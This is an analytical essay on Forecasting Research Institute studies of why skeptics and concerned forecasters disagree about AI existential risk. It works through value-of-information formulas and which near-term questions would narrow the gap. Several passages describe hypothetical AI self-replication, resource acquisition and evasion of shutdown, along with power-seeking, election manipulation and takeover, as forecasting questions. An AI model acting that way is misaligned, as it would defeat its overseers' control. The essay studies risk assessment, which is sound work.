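Most participants thought reasonably well of the other group. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. But FRI asked for a general opinion of the other group and did not directly ask during the project whether participants felt understood. Some commented that the other side had misunderstood their arguments or got its facts wrong.

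Rosenberg and colleagues call the study "moderate evidence" in their summary, and "strong evidence" in their conclusion, that poor engagement, weak participants and mutual misunderstanding do not explain the disagreement. "Moderate" seems more accurate. The study does rule out, at least for these 22 people, the idea that superforecasters are unworried only because they have never come across the arguments. The skeptics had read the arguments and discussed them with specialists, and could repeat them accurately.

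It is harder to rule out that people differ in how well they can judge the arguments they can repeat. Someone can write that alignment is unsolved without knowing enough about machine learning to tell a stubborn problem from a temporary one. A person who writes that long theoretical arguments often fail may not have made hundreds of forecasts and seen which kinds of reasoning led to errors. Such experience takes years to acquire, so a few hours of calls with opponents won't provide it.

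Some technical disagreements also remained. Gus doubted that larger versions of existing models would lead to AI that might threaten humanity, and thought such AI would require, among other things, "notions of causality". McCluskey had made some headway against a similar objection in 2022. Gus may be right, but this is a disagreement about how AI works, and further evidence or a more detailed discussion could still change someone's mind.

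### Killing most people and killing everyone

The skeptics argued that killing everybody would be difficult, so the groups may have disagreed mainly about survivors. An AI disaster that left a few million people alive in remote places might not count as an existential catastrophe under FRI's definition. Two people who expected the same disaster could still give very different forecasts if they disagreed about what would happen to those survivors.

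FRI checked this by asking for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics. These medians differ by a factor of 32, compared with 167 for the groups' final forecasts of existential catastrophe, although the gap in percentage points is larger (31 against about 20).

A rough calculation suggests that most of the disagreement was about whether AI would kill people on a vast scale. Dividing each group's final median for existential catastrophe by its median for 60% deaths gives roughly the chance that a disaster on that scale would turn out to be existential, which is about 12% for the skeptics and 63% for the concerned group. As with the similar figures for the 2022 tournament, this is only an approximation, and an existential catastrophe could also unfold more slowly.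 On these numbers, the groups differ by a factor of about five over whether humanity would survive or recover from such a disaster, and by a factor of 32 over whether the disaster would happen at all.

The groups may also have had different disasters in mind. FRI counted AI as the cause of any catastrophe that would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. Blake, who gave a 1.5% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, pointed out that this definition would probably cover a lethal virus designed with AI's help, or a nuclear war that broke out because AI had shifted the balance of power. Blake expected AI to be so widely used by then that almost any catastrophe short of an asteroid strike would involve it. A forecast based on such cases is weak evidence about the chance of an AI turning against humanity on its own, which was the concerned group's main fear.

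Both of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions concerned death or collapse on an enormous scale, but many people who worry about AI also worry about other outcomes. One reader of the institute's summary, whose probabilities were otherwise similar to the concerned group's, thought the emphasis on extinction might be misleading, because extinction seemed perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. The participant who moved some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover made much the same distinction. Someone who expects AI to seize power and leave most people alive could give a fairly low forecast of existential catastrophe and still be very worried about AI.

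## How to measure whether a question would narrow a disagreement

Discussion had changed the two groups' views very little, but events might change them more. Participants also made conditional forecasts on near-term questions, almost all of which would resolve by 2030. FRI used these to estimate how much each answer would narrow the gap between skeptics and concerned researchers. According to the study's abstract, one of the best questions would close the gap by about 5%. The formula behind this figure has several choices built into it, and the figure is easy to misread without knowing those choices.

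### What one person expects to learn

For each question, participants estimated P(U), P(C) and P(U given C). FRI calculated P(U given not-C) from these using the law of total probability. The four numbers are therefore always consistent, but any carelessness in the first three carries over into the fourth, and participants spent only about ten minutes on most of these questions.

The conditional forecasts are ambiguous because a participant might consider only the effect of the event, or everything the event would reveal about the world of 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants did the second. Someone who thinks regulation reduces risk could therefore be more worried in a world where it has passed, since governments may have acted because AI had become alarming. So the measures below show what an answer would be evidence of, but very little about whether the event itself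 would be good or bad.

Value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects an answer to change their own forecast. FRI bases it on the log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. With base-10 logarithms, a probability of 10% scores −1, 1% scores −2, and 100% scores 0.

Suppose new evidence moves a forecast from p to p′. If p′ is the right probability given the evidence, the forecaster's expected gain in log score from making the change is

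KL(p′, p) = p′ × log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) × log((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

The first term covers the case in which the catastrophe happens and the second the case in which it does not. Statisticians call the total the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the forecast stays where it was and positive if it moves in either direction. Before C resolves, the forecaster doesn't know which answer will come, so VOI averages the two possible gains:

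VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × KL(P(U given not-C), P(U))

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an invented forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will go up to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will go down to 15.7%. The gain from a yes is

0.28 × log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.80) = 0.0409 − 0.0329 = 0.0080

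The same calculation for a no gives 0.0027. Her VOI is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or 0.0045.

By itself, 0.0045 means little to anybody. FRI compares it with the VOI of the best question Alice could possibly ask, which is U itself. An infallible oracle would send her to 100% with probability 0.20 and to 0% with probability 0.80, so the maximum is

0.20 × log(1/0.20) + 0.80 × log(1/0.80) = 0.217

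Her question achieves 2.08% of this maximum, a figure called its percent of maximum (POM). Although the news would move her by four or eight points, the percentage is small because an oracle is a demanding standard. Rosenberg and colleagues consider it relatively high, close to the values for the concerned group's best questions.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate FRI project that used VOI to rank questions generated in interviews with experts. The paper points out that, because VOI is weighted by probability, an event can have a low VOI even if it would greatly change someone's forecast, provided that the person thinks it extremely unlikely. VOI is therefore better suited to choosing which questions to watch than to judging which events should alarm people most.

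### Why FRI used logarithms

Many participants gave very low forecasts, and Rosenberg and colleagues argue that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Measuring in percentage points would make the second move thirty times as large, even though the first doubles the risk.

Logarithms only partly correct this. The divergence is 0.00017 for the move from 0.1% to 0.2% and 0.0015 for the move from 15% to 18%, so the second still counts for almost nine times as much. The order reverses only after dividing each divergence by the maximum for its starting forecast, which gives 4.9% for the first move and 0.8% for the second. Using percent of maximum therefore makes the numbers easier to read and also gives a skeptic's small updates their weight.

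The maximum is about seventy times as large for the median concerned participant, who started at 25%, as for the median skeptic, who started at 0.1%. The oracle is worth 0.24 for the concerned participant but only 0.0034 for the skeptic, because it will almost certainly confirm what the skeptic already believes. A crux can therefore move a skeptic's forecast by fewer points than a concerned participant's and still achieve a larger share of the maximum, as two of the report's examples show. In one, the concerned forecaster described earlier will move from 25% to either 6.2% or 29.7%, which achieves about 5% of her maximum. In the other, a skeptic at 1% also sees a 20% chance of a yes, and will move to 3.37% after a yes or 0.41% after a no. These forecasts are only three points apart, but the crux achieves about 9.5% of the skeptic's maximum.

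Expressing the result as a percentage of the maximum makes skeptics and concerned participants comparable. But when the maximum is tiny, the percentage depends on very small forecasts. FRI's survey of the public showed in 2022 that these are the forecasts most sensitive to a question's wording.

### From one person to two

A question can be informative to both members of a pair without bringing them together. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer would reduce the disagreement between them, so it needs a measure of disagreement. FRI uses the same divergence in both directions. It takes what Bob would gain in log score by adopting Alice's forecast if she were right, and adds what Alice would gain by adopting Bob's if he were right. When their forecasts are p and q, the sum simplifies to

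D(p, q) = KL(p, q) + KL(q, p) = (p − q) × (log odds of p − log odds of q)

The odds of p are p/(1 − p), so a 20% forecast has odds of 0.25. The first factor in D is the gap in points. The second factor is close to the logarithm of the forecasts' ratio when both forecasts are small. D therefore combines points and ratios, the two ways of describing the gap that gave such different impressions of the tournament's results.

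The next step is to compare D today with its expected value after C resolves. An expected value requires a probability for C, and the two people usually disagree about that too. FRI combines their views by multiplying their odds on C, taking the square root and converting the result back into a probability, r. Rosenberg and colleagues prefer this to a simple average because they regard probabilities as more multiplicative than additive. It also ensures that the combined chances of a yes and a no add up to one. Then

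VOD = D now − [r × D if C + (1 − r) × D if not-C]

C is a convergent crux for the pair if its VOD is positive and a divergent crux if its VOD is negative. A question can at most eliminate the disagreement, so the maximum VOD is the pair's current disagreement (D now). Dividing the VOD by this maximum gives the POM.

We can check the formulas against an example in the study's technical appendix. Alice gives AGI a 99% chance of arriving, and catastrophe a 60% chance whether or not it does. Bob gives each a 1% chance, but would change his estimate of catastrophe to 60% if AGI arrives and to 0.4% if it doesn't. D is 1.28 now, and would be 0 if AGI arrives and about 1.5 if it doesn't. Their odds on AGI are 99 and 1/99, which multiply to 1, so r is 50% and VOD is 0.52. All of these match the published values. Alice and Bob would disagree slightly more if AGI didn't arrive, so even a strong convergent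 crux can widen a disagreement in one of its two outcomes.

### Blake and Yael: where the 5% comes from

FRI paired each of the eleven skeptics with each of the eleven concerned participants, calculated VOD for all 121 pairs on each question, and reported the median. Its best convergent crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. When FRI ranked the pairs by POM, the median pair was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group.

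| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| P(C) | 15% | 31.5% |
| P(U given C) | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| P(U given not-C) | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake's odds on C are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.17%. The disagreement is then:

- now: 0.227 × 2.171 = 0.4928
- after a yes: 0.3028 × 2.299 = 0.6961
- after a no: 0.1921 × 2.087 = 0.4010

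The expected disagreement after C resolves is 0.2217 × 0.6961 + 0.7783 × 0.4010, or 0.4664. VOD is the initial disagreement, 0.4928, minus this value, or 0.0264. Calculated from unrounded values, VOD is 5.35% of the initial disagreement, which is the 5% in the study's abstract.

Nearly all the change would be in Yael's forecast. On the same figures, Yael's VOI is 0.0032, more than 4,000 times Blake's 0.00000075. If AI turns out to have the dangerous abilities, Yael will become more worried and Blake will barely react, so they will disagree more than they do today. They will disagree less only if the answer is no, which both think more likely.

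Rosenberg and colleagues also express the result in percentage points, as a fall in the gap from 22.7 to 21.48. This takes the 5.35%, which is a reduction in D, and applies it to the raw gap. Weighting the raw gaps directly gives a slightly different answer:

0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 = 21.7

The expected fall is then about 1 point instead of 1.2, or 4.6% of the gap instead of 5.35%. The abstract's "approximately 1 percentage point" is fair on either calculation, but a percentage reduction in D will not generally equal the percentage reduction in the raw gap.

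Readers can repeat the exercise for other pairs using the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public archive of the study's code and data that lists the participants' conditional forecasts by pseudonym.

### Riley and Claire: a question that drives people apart

The strongest divergent crux was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. For this question, the median pair was Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%.

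Riley gives the researchers a 20% chance of changing their minds, and would go down to 15% if they did. The law of total probability then implies a rise to 33.75% if they didn't. Claire gives the event a 1% chance and would ignore it either way. Combining their odds gives an r of 4.8%. D is 2.590 now, 1.237 after a yes and 2.939 after a no, so its expected value is

0.048 × 1.237 + 0.952 × 2.939 = 2.857

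That is an increase of 0.268, so the POM is −10.33%. Rosenberg and colleagues again apply the percentage to the raw gap and report that the gap would grow from 30 points to 33.1. Weighting the raw gaps directly gives about 32.9 points.

Claire's initial forecast of 0.0000001% looks like a mistake. The only participant who started at that figure later said it was a typo for one in a million, or 0.0001%. Correcting it makes little difference here. VOD shrinks from −0.27 to −0.18, but the initial disagreement shrinks as well, and the POM is −10.8%.

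The method of combining the two probabilities matters more. A simple average of Riley's 20% and Claire's 1% is 10.5%, more than twice FRI's figure. Using it changes the POM from −10.33% to −6.6%. For Blake and Yael, whose probabilities are closer together, a simple average changes the POM only from 5.35% to 4.7%.

### What makes the expected gap narrow

The raw gap shows most clearly why one question brings people's forecasts closer together and the other moves them further apart. A person's *swing* is their forecast after a yes minus their forecast after a no. It is positive if a yes would worry them and negative if a yes would reassure them. Yael's swing is 11.1 points, and Blake's is about 0.024.

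Yael's forecast today is the average of Yael's two conditional forecasts, with a weight of 31.5% on the yes. FRI calculates the expected future forecast with a weight of 22.17% instead. The difference between the two averages is the difference in weights times the swing. Doing the same for Blake and subtracting gives

expected change in gap = (r − Yael's P(C)) × Yael's swing − (r − Blake's P(C)) × Blake's swing

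The first term is (0.2217 − 0.315) × 11.1, or −1.035 points. The second subtracts another 0.002, so the expected fall is 1.04 points. The formula works as long as the more worried person's forecast stays higher than the other's whatever the answer, as Yael's does.

A question can therefore narrow the expected gap only if at least one person would update on the answer and the two people disagree about P(C). If neither would update, both swings are zero. If they agree about P(C), r equals their shared probability, and both brackets are zero however large the swings are. FRI's own measure is stricter. D is a convex function of the two forecasts, so its average over the two outcomes is never lower than its value at the average forecasts. Two people who agree about P(C) therefore always have a VOD of zero or less.

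These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because the direction of the disagreement also matters. Yael is more worried than Blake and gives the alarming result a higher probability, so judged by their combined probability, Yael should expect to be reassured. Riley is more worried than Claire but also more hopeful that the researchers will report good news. Their combined probability is much closer to Claire's, which implies that Riley will probably be disappointed. The formula gives (0.048 − 0.20) × −18.75, an increase of about 2.9 points.

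Yael expects zero movement on average. With Yael's 31.5% for r, the expected gap hardly changes and the POM is about −0.2%. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap shrinks by 1.8 points and the POM is 9.6%, so only Blake expects the answer to bring Yael closer. The 5.35% figure is a compromise between their two views.

Rosenberg and colleagues use this difference in an alternative version of VOI, which combines one group's probability of C with the other group's updates. It measures how much one group expects the other to learn. If skeptics expect the concerned group to learn much more from a question than the concerned group expects to, the two groups have an opportunity to bet.

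The most convergent question would be one where two people disagree only about how likely the event is. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a pair who put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and 40%. Both would move to 90% if AI caused transformative economic growth by 2030, and both would fall below 1% if it didn't. They put the chance of such growth at 1% and 44%, which accounts for almost their entire disagreement, so the question scores 99.3% of the maximum. This is the purest case of the parameter reading, and the decisive parameter would be visible by 2030.

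The expected gap between two forecasters is an average, so it can stay the same even when the answer to a question is certain to change their disagreement. Suppose a worried forecaster at 20% and a skeptic at 0.1% both give some event a 50% chance. The worried forecaster will move to 5% if it happens and 35% if it doesn't, and the skeptic won't move. The expected gap afterwards is 19.9 points, the same as now, but the actual gap will be either 4.9 or 34.9 points, and neither forecaster can say beforehand which. The VOD is −0.042 and the POM about −8.7%, which makes the question a fairly strong divergent crux despite an even chance that the answer will bring the two much closer together.

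## 2023–2024: which near-term questions mattered, and the search for better ones

VOI and VOD can only rank questions that somebody has thought of. In the spring of 2023, FRI and its participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and FRI also considered suggestions from AI experts it was interviewing for another project. Every two weeks, staff picked about eleven promising ideas, quickly turned them into forecasting questions and asked everyone for "flash" forecasts, which took about ten minutes each. This produced 33 flash questions. Rosenberg and colleagues then developed more rigorous questions from the most promising ideas, and participants spent about an hour on each of four. One of the four, on economic growth, extended to 2070. The other three and all 33 flash questions resolve by 2030.

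The biggest cut, from 250 ideas to 33, relied on the staff's judgement, so nobody knows how the discarded ideas would have scored. These are ten of the questions that survived:

| Event by 2030 | P(C) | P(U given C) | P(U given not-C) | VOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1.00% | 22.8% / 0.10% | +5.35% |
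| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% | +2.11% |
| The computing power needed for leading AI performance falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.30% | 23.1% / 0.10% | +1.43% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1.00% | 16.7% / 0.02% | +0.57% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 25% / 0.10% | +0.09% |
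| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% | 25% / 0.19% | 0.00% |
| AI kills large, increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.30% | 23.4% / 0.10% | −0.89% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | 23.8% / 0.10% | −1.95% |
| Governments adopt a set of AI policies (tagged "Muehlhauser policies") | 65% / 15% | 20% / 0.10% | 22.9% / 0.10% | −7.10% |
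| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% | −10.33% |

Each cell gives the concerned group's median first and the skeptics' second. VOD is given for the median pair, as a percentage of the maximum. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't have to be consistent with each other as one person's forecasts do. For example, the skeptics' figures for lethal technology imply a current forecast of 0.3%, about three times their actual median.

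By median VOD, 15 of the 36 questions would narrow the disagreement, 14 would widen it and seven would make no difference. Only the METR question reached 3% of the maximum. The next best question, at 2.81%, was whether an AI-controlled robot could assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

The concerned group gave the higher median probability on 29 of the 36 questions. Its members thought new AI abilities, disasters and government action were more likely than the skeptics did. They may have expected a more eventful decade, or just been readier to give high probabilities to unusual events. Either way, this pattern largely explains which questions narrow the gap. If FRI's combined probabilities are right, questions about alarming events, like Yael, will tend to reassure the concerned group, and questions about good news, like Riley, will tend to disappoint it. Most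 of the strongly divergent questions are about good news: researchers becoming less worried, governments adopting policies, or a solution to alignment.

### Can AI copy itself and avoid being shut down?

The best convergent question is whether ARC Evals, since renamed METR, or a project with similar aims will conclude by 31 December 2030 that state-of-the-art models can devise effective strategies for replicating autonomously, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation when operating "in the wild", outside a controlled environment. Evading deactivation could mean very different things. An AI might do it by renting servers from several companies, so that some copies survive if one company deletes the others. Or it might have to break into secure data centres and hide there, which is much harder.

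The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median skeptic 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues report that it was the best convergent question for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting 33 for whom the hour-long version was best and 16 for whom an almost identical flash version was. No other question was best for more than seven pairs.

Asking the METR question twice also provides a rough check on the method. The concerned group's median probability fell from 40% in the flash version to 25% in the longer, more rigorous one, and the skeptics' probability of catastrophe if the question resolved yes rose from 0.25% to 1%. VOD was still almost the same, at 5.69% and 5.35% of the maximum. It was less stable for a question about AI killing people in escalating incidents, which went from a weak convergent crux in the flash version (+1.01%) to a weak divergent one in the longer version (−0.89%).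 The METR result therefore looks fairly solid, but small differences elsewhere in the ranking mean little.

As with Blake and Yael, most of the expected narrowing comes from the possibility that METR finds nothing. The concerned group's median forecast would then fall from 25% to 22.8%, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. The skeptics' median would stay at 0.1%. The skeptics would react proportionally more to a yes, but this has little effect on the expected narrowing because a yes has only about a 5.5% chance when the two groups' median probabilities are combined using FRI's method.

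A yes answer would raise the median skeptic's forecast tenfold, to 1%. James was the only skeptic who said these abilities were not very likely to be dangerous. He pointed out that a model might only just meet the criteria, that it could meet them without being loose in the world or harming anyone, and that a positive finding would probably make people work harder on safety.

The concerned group disagreed more about what a yes would mean. Xander would add ten percentage points to his forecast because dangerous AI would seem closer. Zoe would be "a bit less worried", since evaluations good enough to reveal such behaviour by 2030 would be good news. Riley expected a better policy response but less time to prepare, and wrote "I don't know how it all washes out". These differences help explain why the group's median after a yes is only about two points higher than its median after a no.

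They also show how much the effect varies between pairs, which the 5% figure leaves out. For Riley and the skeptic Flint, the question would remove 23% of the disagreement in expectation. Riley gives a yes a 55% chance, and Riley's forecast would fall from 30% to about 24% after a no. Flint thinks a yes very unlikely and would barely react to either answer. For many other pairs the question would make no difference, and a few would end up further apart. The robotics question would also have mixed effects, slightly reducing disagreement for the median pair but increasing it by 10% between Yael and Flint, because Flint thinks such a robot much more likely than Yael does and would not be worried by it.

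As the parameter reading predicts, the groups disagree a lot about whether the abilities will appear by 2030. But if everyone assumed that METR had found them, the medians would still be 25% and 1%. The ratio between them would fall substantially, from 250 to 25, while the gap would shrink by only about one percentage point. Most of the disagreement in percentage points is therefore about what would happen after such a finding, or what it would mean.

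### Whose change of mind would matter?

The strongest divergent question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would halve their estimates by 2030. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6% if they did and rise to 32% if they did not. The median skeptic's would stay at 0.1% either way.

Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question would not change their forecasts, and the other two would become less worried. Gus said the researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if their arguments didn't convince him now, he was not sure he should follow them when they changed their minds. He added that it would depend on their reasons, which the question did not specify. This is a sensible position. A skeptic who already considers a group's estimates far too high also learns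 little when the group halves them.

The skeptics' most informative question was about their own side: whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030, up from about 0.4% in 2022. The median skeptic gave this a 5% chance and would raise their own estimate to 1% if it happened, which would still be at most a fifth of the median superforecaster's.

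Each group's most informative question was therefore whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. The concerned group would also give some weight to superforecasters' views, but most skeptics would give none to those of alignment researchers. For the median concerned participant, the superforecaster question achieved 0.43% of the maximum VOI, compared with 2.43% for the alignment researcher question. For the median skeptic, the figures were 1.15% and zero.

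Rosenberg and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may go along with their peers for social reasons, or they may assume that people whose reasoning they trust would change their minds only because of important new information. The researchers think the second is more likely. If they are right, these questions stand in for evidence that nobody has yet identified, so they don't help much in working out what would settle the dispute. A policymaker who learns that skeptics will follow superforecasters still needs to know what would persuade the superforecasters. The skeptic group also included nine superforecasters from the tournament, so the group was partly predicting its own members' future opinions.

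Forecasters' trust in their own kind of expert is good evidence for the worldview reading, but it could also follow from a disagreement over parameters. Anyone who thinks alignment researchers have badly overestimated the risk for years has a reason to discount what they say next.

The rest of the two groups' top five questions did not overlap either. After the superforecaster question, the skeptics' most informative questions, ranked by median VOI, were:

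- whether a panel of top superforecasters would be more than 90% confident that technology capable of causing human extinction will exist by 2100;
- whether an AI would autonomously and intentionally change or heavily influence the result of a democratic election;
- whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI that had cost at least $10 million to develop, after it displayed power-seeking behaviour such as taking over a bank account or manipulating people;
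- whether an intergovernmental body with a budget above $20 million, including the US and China, would promote AI safety standards and understand existential risk in the eyes of alignment organisations.

For the concerned group, the questions were war between major powers, the two versions of the METR question, and a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it believed should work.

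These lists fit each side's arguments. Skeptics wanted evidence of lethal technology and actual misbehaviour, while concerned participants mostly wanted to know whether alignment was solvable. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that investigating one group's uncertainties would often do little to persuade the other.

The lack of overlap depends partly on the ranking method. Ranking by the median percentage of maximum VOI instead puts the METR question second for the skeptics, at 0.90%, and keeps it in the concerned group's top five, at 1.35%. It is then the only question that ranks high for both groups, which makes its success as a convergent crux less surprising.

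Skeptics were also more open to changing their minds than the group medians suggest. FRI identified the question that would be most informative to each participant. The median skeptic's best question scored 9.5% of the maximum, and the median concerned participant's scored 5.3%. The best question for skeptics as a group scored only 1.15%, because different skeptics would react to different things. Some of the difference between the individual and group scores is probably noise, since picking each person's highest score from 36 rough estimates tends to exaggerate it.

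### Questions that would change nothing

Six questions had no value of information for the median person in either group:

- **US growth:** the economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030.
- **Required testing:** the US government requires developers to test AI systems before deploying them.
- **AI articles and apps:** AI alone writes at least five review articles published in leading journals, and at least five apps that reach Apple's top ten.
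- **Politicisation:** the share of Americans who call AI a top priority for the president and Congress is at least twice as high in one party as in the other.
- **Demonstrations of instrumental convergence:** at least four peer-reviewed examples show AI models in different fields independently pursuing goals such as acquiring resources.
- **Opinion in other fields:** at least 40% of a panel of 100 biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complexity researchers agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such goals.

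Several of these questions are prominent in public arguments about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues had expected economic growth to matter more, but over half of each group thought it irrelevant to the risk. Some participants saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe. Others pointed out that 4% growth would not be very surprising, since the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s without AI.

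The testing requirement is perhaps the most instructive example of how people can disagree widely about a near-term question without it being a crux. The median concerned participant thought it 80% likely and the median skeptic 10%, the largest difference in percentage points on any of the 36 questions. The answer will show whose expectations about regulation were better, but it won't bring the median participants' forecasts of catastrophe any closer together.

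A score of zero can also reflect poor wording. Both groups thought instrumental convergence was important, and related questions about power-seeking and avoiding shutdown did fairly well. The question about published demonstrations of it did badly because participants thought such papers were easy to produce, and Gus had already reviewed one that claimed to show instrumental convergence. Wesley said his answer depended so heavily on who judged the examples that it was "essentially meaningless even for a flash forecast". A median of zero also doesn't mean that everyone's score was zero, and all six were flash questions.

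### Red flags and green flags

Because VOI gives little weight to unlikely events, FRI also looked for *red flags*, which would greatly raise someone's forecast if they happened, and *green flags*, which would greatly lower it.

If AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. If METR found the three dangerous abilities, or an AI autonomously swung an election, the forecast would rise to 1% or more. The skeptics considered all three events very unlikely, with median probabilities of about 0.25% for the escalating deaths, 1% for the METR finding, and 0.3% or 0.4% for the election (the study gives both figures).

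In the hour-long version, the median concerned participant would react differently to the escalating deaths, with a lower forecast after a yes (17%) than after a no (23.4%). Some participants may have expected such disasters to frighten governments into acting, although the median after a yes was 37% in the flash version. On the hour-long figures, a yes would leave the two groups' medians a factor of 13 apart, far closer than the METR question would bring them. The question still has a slightly negative VOD because both groups think such deaths very unlikely by 2030.

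The concerned group's clearest red flag was an officially declared war between two of the US, China, the EU and Russia that lasted at least a year, which would raise the group's median forecast to 40%. The most powerful green flag was a theoretical solution to alignment, which would lower the median to 2%. Another was a language model that would never describe violence, whatever the input, while remaining useful for a wide range of tasks, which would lower the median to 8%. Several participants explained that this question mattered mainly because it required "robust theoretical reasoning" to show that the model would never fail, which would mean that researchers had learned a great deal about how such models work.

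The skeptics also gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance, but such a solution would not change their median forecast. A panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether the solution counted, so this was partly another question about whom to trust. The events that would lower the skeptics' forecast involved slower AI development. Their median would halve to 0.05% if annual global corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level or less, and would fall to 0.09% if international agreements enforced a pause in AI research for at least six months. Many skeptics expected AI to become very powerful eventually, so in their view a delay would make a catastrophe before 2100 less likely.

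Red flags are useful to a government deciding what to monitor, even if they contribute little to expected convergence. They also show that the skeptics' views depend on evidence, since the skeptics say they would multiply their forecast of catastrophe by ten or more after seeing certain events. But the skeptics are predicting their own reactions, and the concerned group's response to policy news in 2023 suggests that people do this poorly.

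### Might better questions exist?

The low scores do not prove that the years to 2030 will reveal little. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that they may have missed the most valuable questions and invite readers to suggest better ones. The scores may also be low because 2030 is so close, because the skeptics' starting forecasts were very low, or because participants imagined different versions of the same event.

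The study did not ask participants what they would think if several surprising things happened together. Ten questions that each removed 5% of the disagreement might not remove half of it when combined, because many would tend to resolve the same way. For instance, an AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown is also more likely to show other kinds of power-seeking. But several warnings together might persuade a skeptic who would dismiss any one of them as a fluke.

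A LessWrong post, *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, makes a more basic objection. It describes FRI's method as asking people many conditional questions about the same final outcome and comparing which ones matter to whom. It argues that people who disagree often see the world differently and think in different basic units. One alternative is for a forecaster to take another person's whole breakdown of the problem, fill in their own probabilities, and calculate the resulting forecast.

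The objection has some force. If one person thinks about AI risk in terms of goals and optimisation, and another in terms of institutions and supply chains, a shared list may contain few questions that matter to both. The different top fives fit that explanation. But participants suggested many of FRI's questions themselves, often while trying to find a crux with an opponent. Swapping breakdowns could help explain why they disagree, but it might not produce an event that anyone could watch for by 2030.

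### The conditional trees study

FRI's other project searched for questions more systematically. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and used the interviews to build *conditional trees*. A conditional tree starts with the current forecast on the ultimate question and branches on whether some event happens. Each branch can divide again at a later event, and every path ends with a new forecast. The ultimate question in this study was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as in the 2022 tournament (a population below 5,000).

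The interviews lasted about an hour. After a short explanation of the method, interviewees gave their probability of extinction and then usually described one plausible path towards it, with increasingly strong warning signs at three successive dates. For each date, they brainstormed possible events, chose one, and estimated how likely extinction would be if that event happened. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either on its own or given that an earlier event on the path had happened. FRI promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the highest-value questions.

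After the interviews, FRI's staff turned the interviewees' ideas into precise questions, trying to preserve the original idea while making it possible to say definitely whether the event had happened. One expert was worried about a "warning shot" in which AI locked many people out of control over their lives. Staff rewrote this as a list of measurable events, such as AI systems in some country freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year, or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

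The interviews yielded 75 questions, too many for anyone to forecast carefully, so eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. Five of FRI's staff or collaborators, who knew the concerned experts' views well, stood in for the experts at this stage, but they were poor substitutes. FRI randomly chose a question about AI buying goods and services on its own from those that both groups had ranked in the bottom half, and real experts then rated it second among the 2030 questions. So FRI may have discarded other questions that the experts would have found informative.

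Superforecasters and experts eventually made fuller forecasts on thirteen of the interview questions. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. The eleven experts each answered a random selection of the questions, so most questions had only four to six expert answers. On average, the experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 16.8% and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%.

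#### Comparison with forecasting platforms

McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the thirteen interview questions were rated more informative than any of these ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

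The best interview question for 2030, on AI locking people out of control over their lives, averaged 3.55% of the maximum VOI. The best platform question for 2030, on whether OpenAI-style "superalignment" research would succeed, scored 0.28%. Two platform questions, on chess and film-making by AI, scored about zero.

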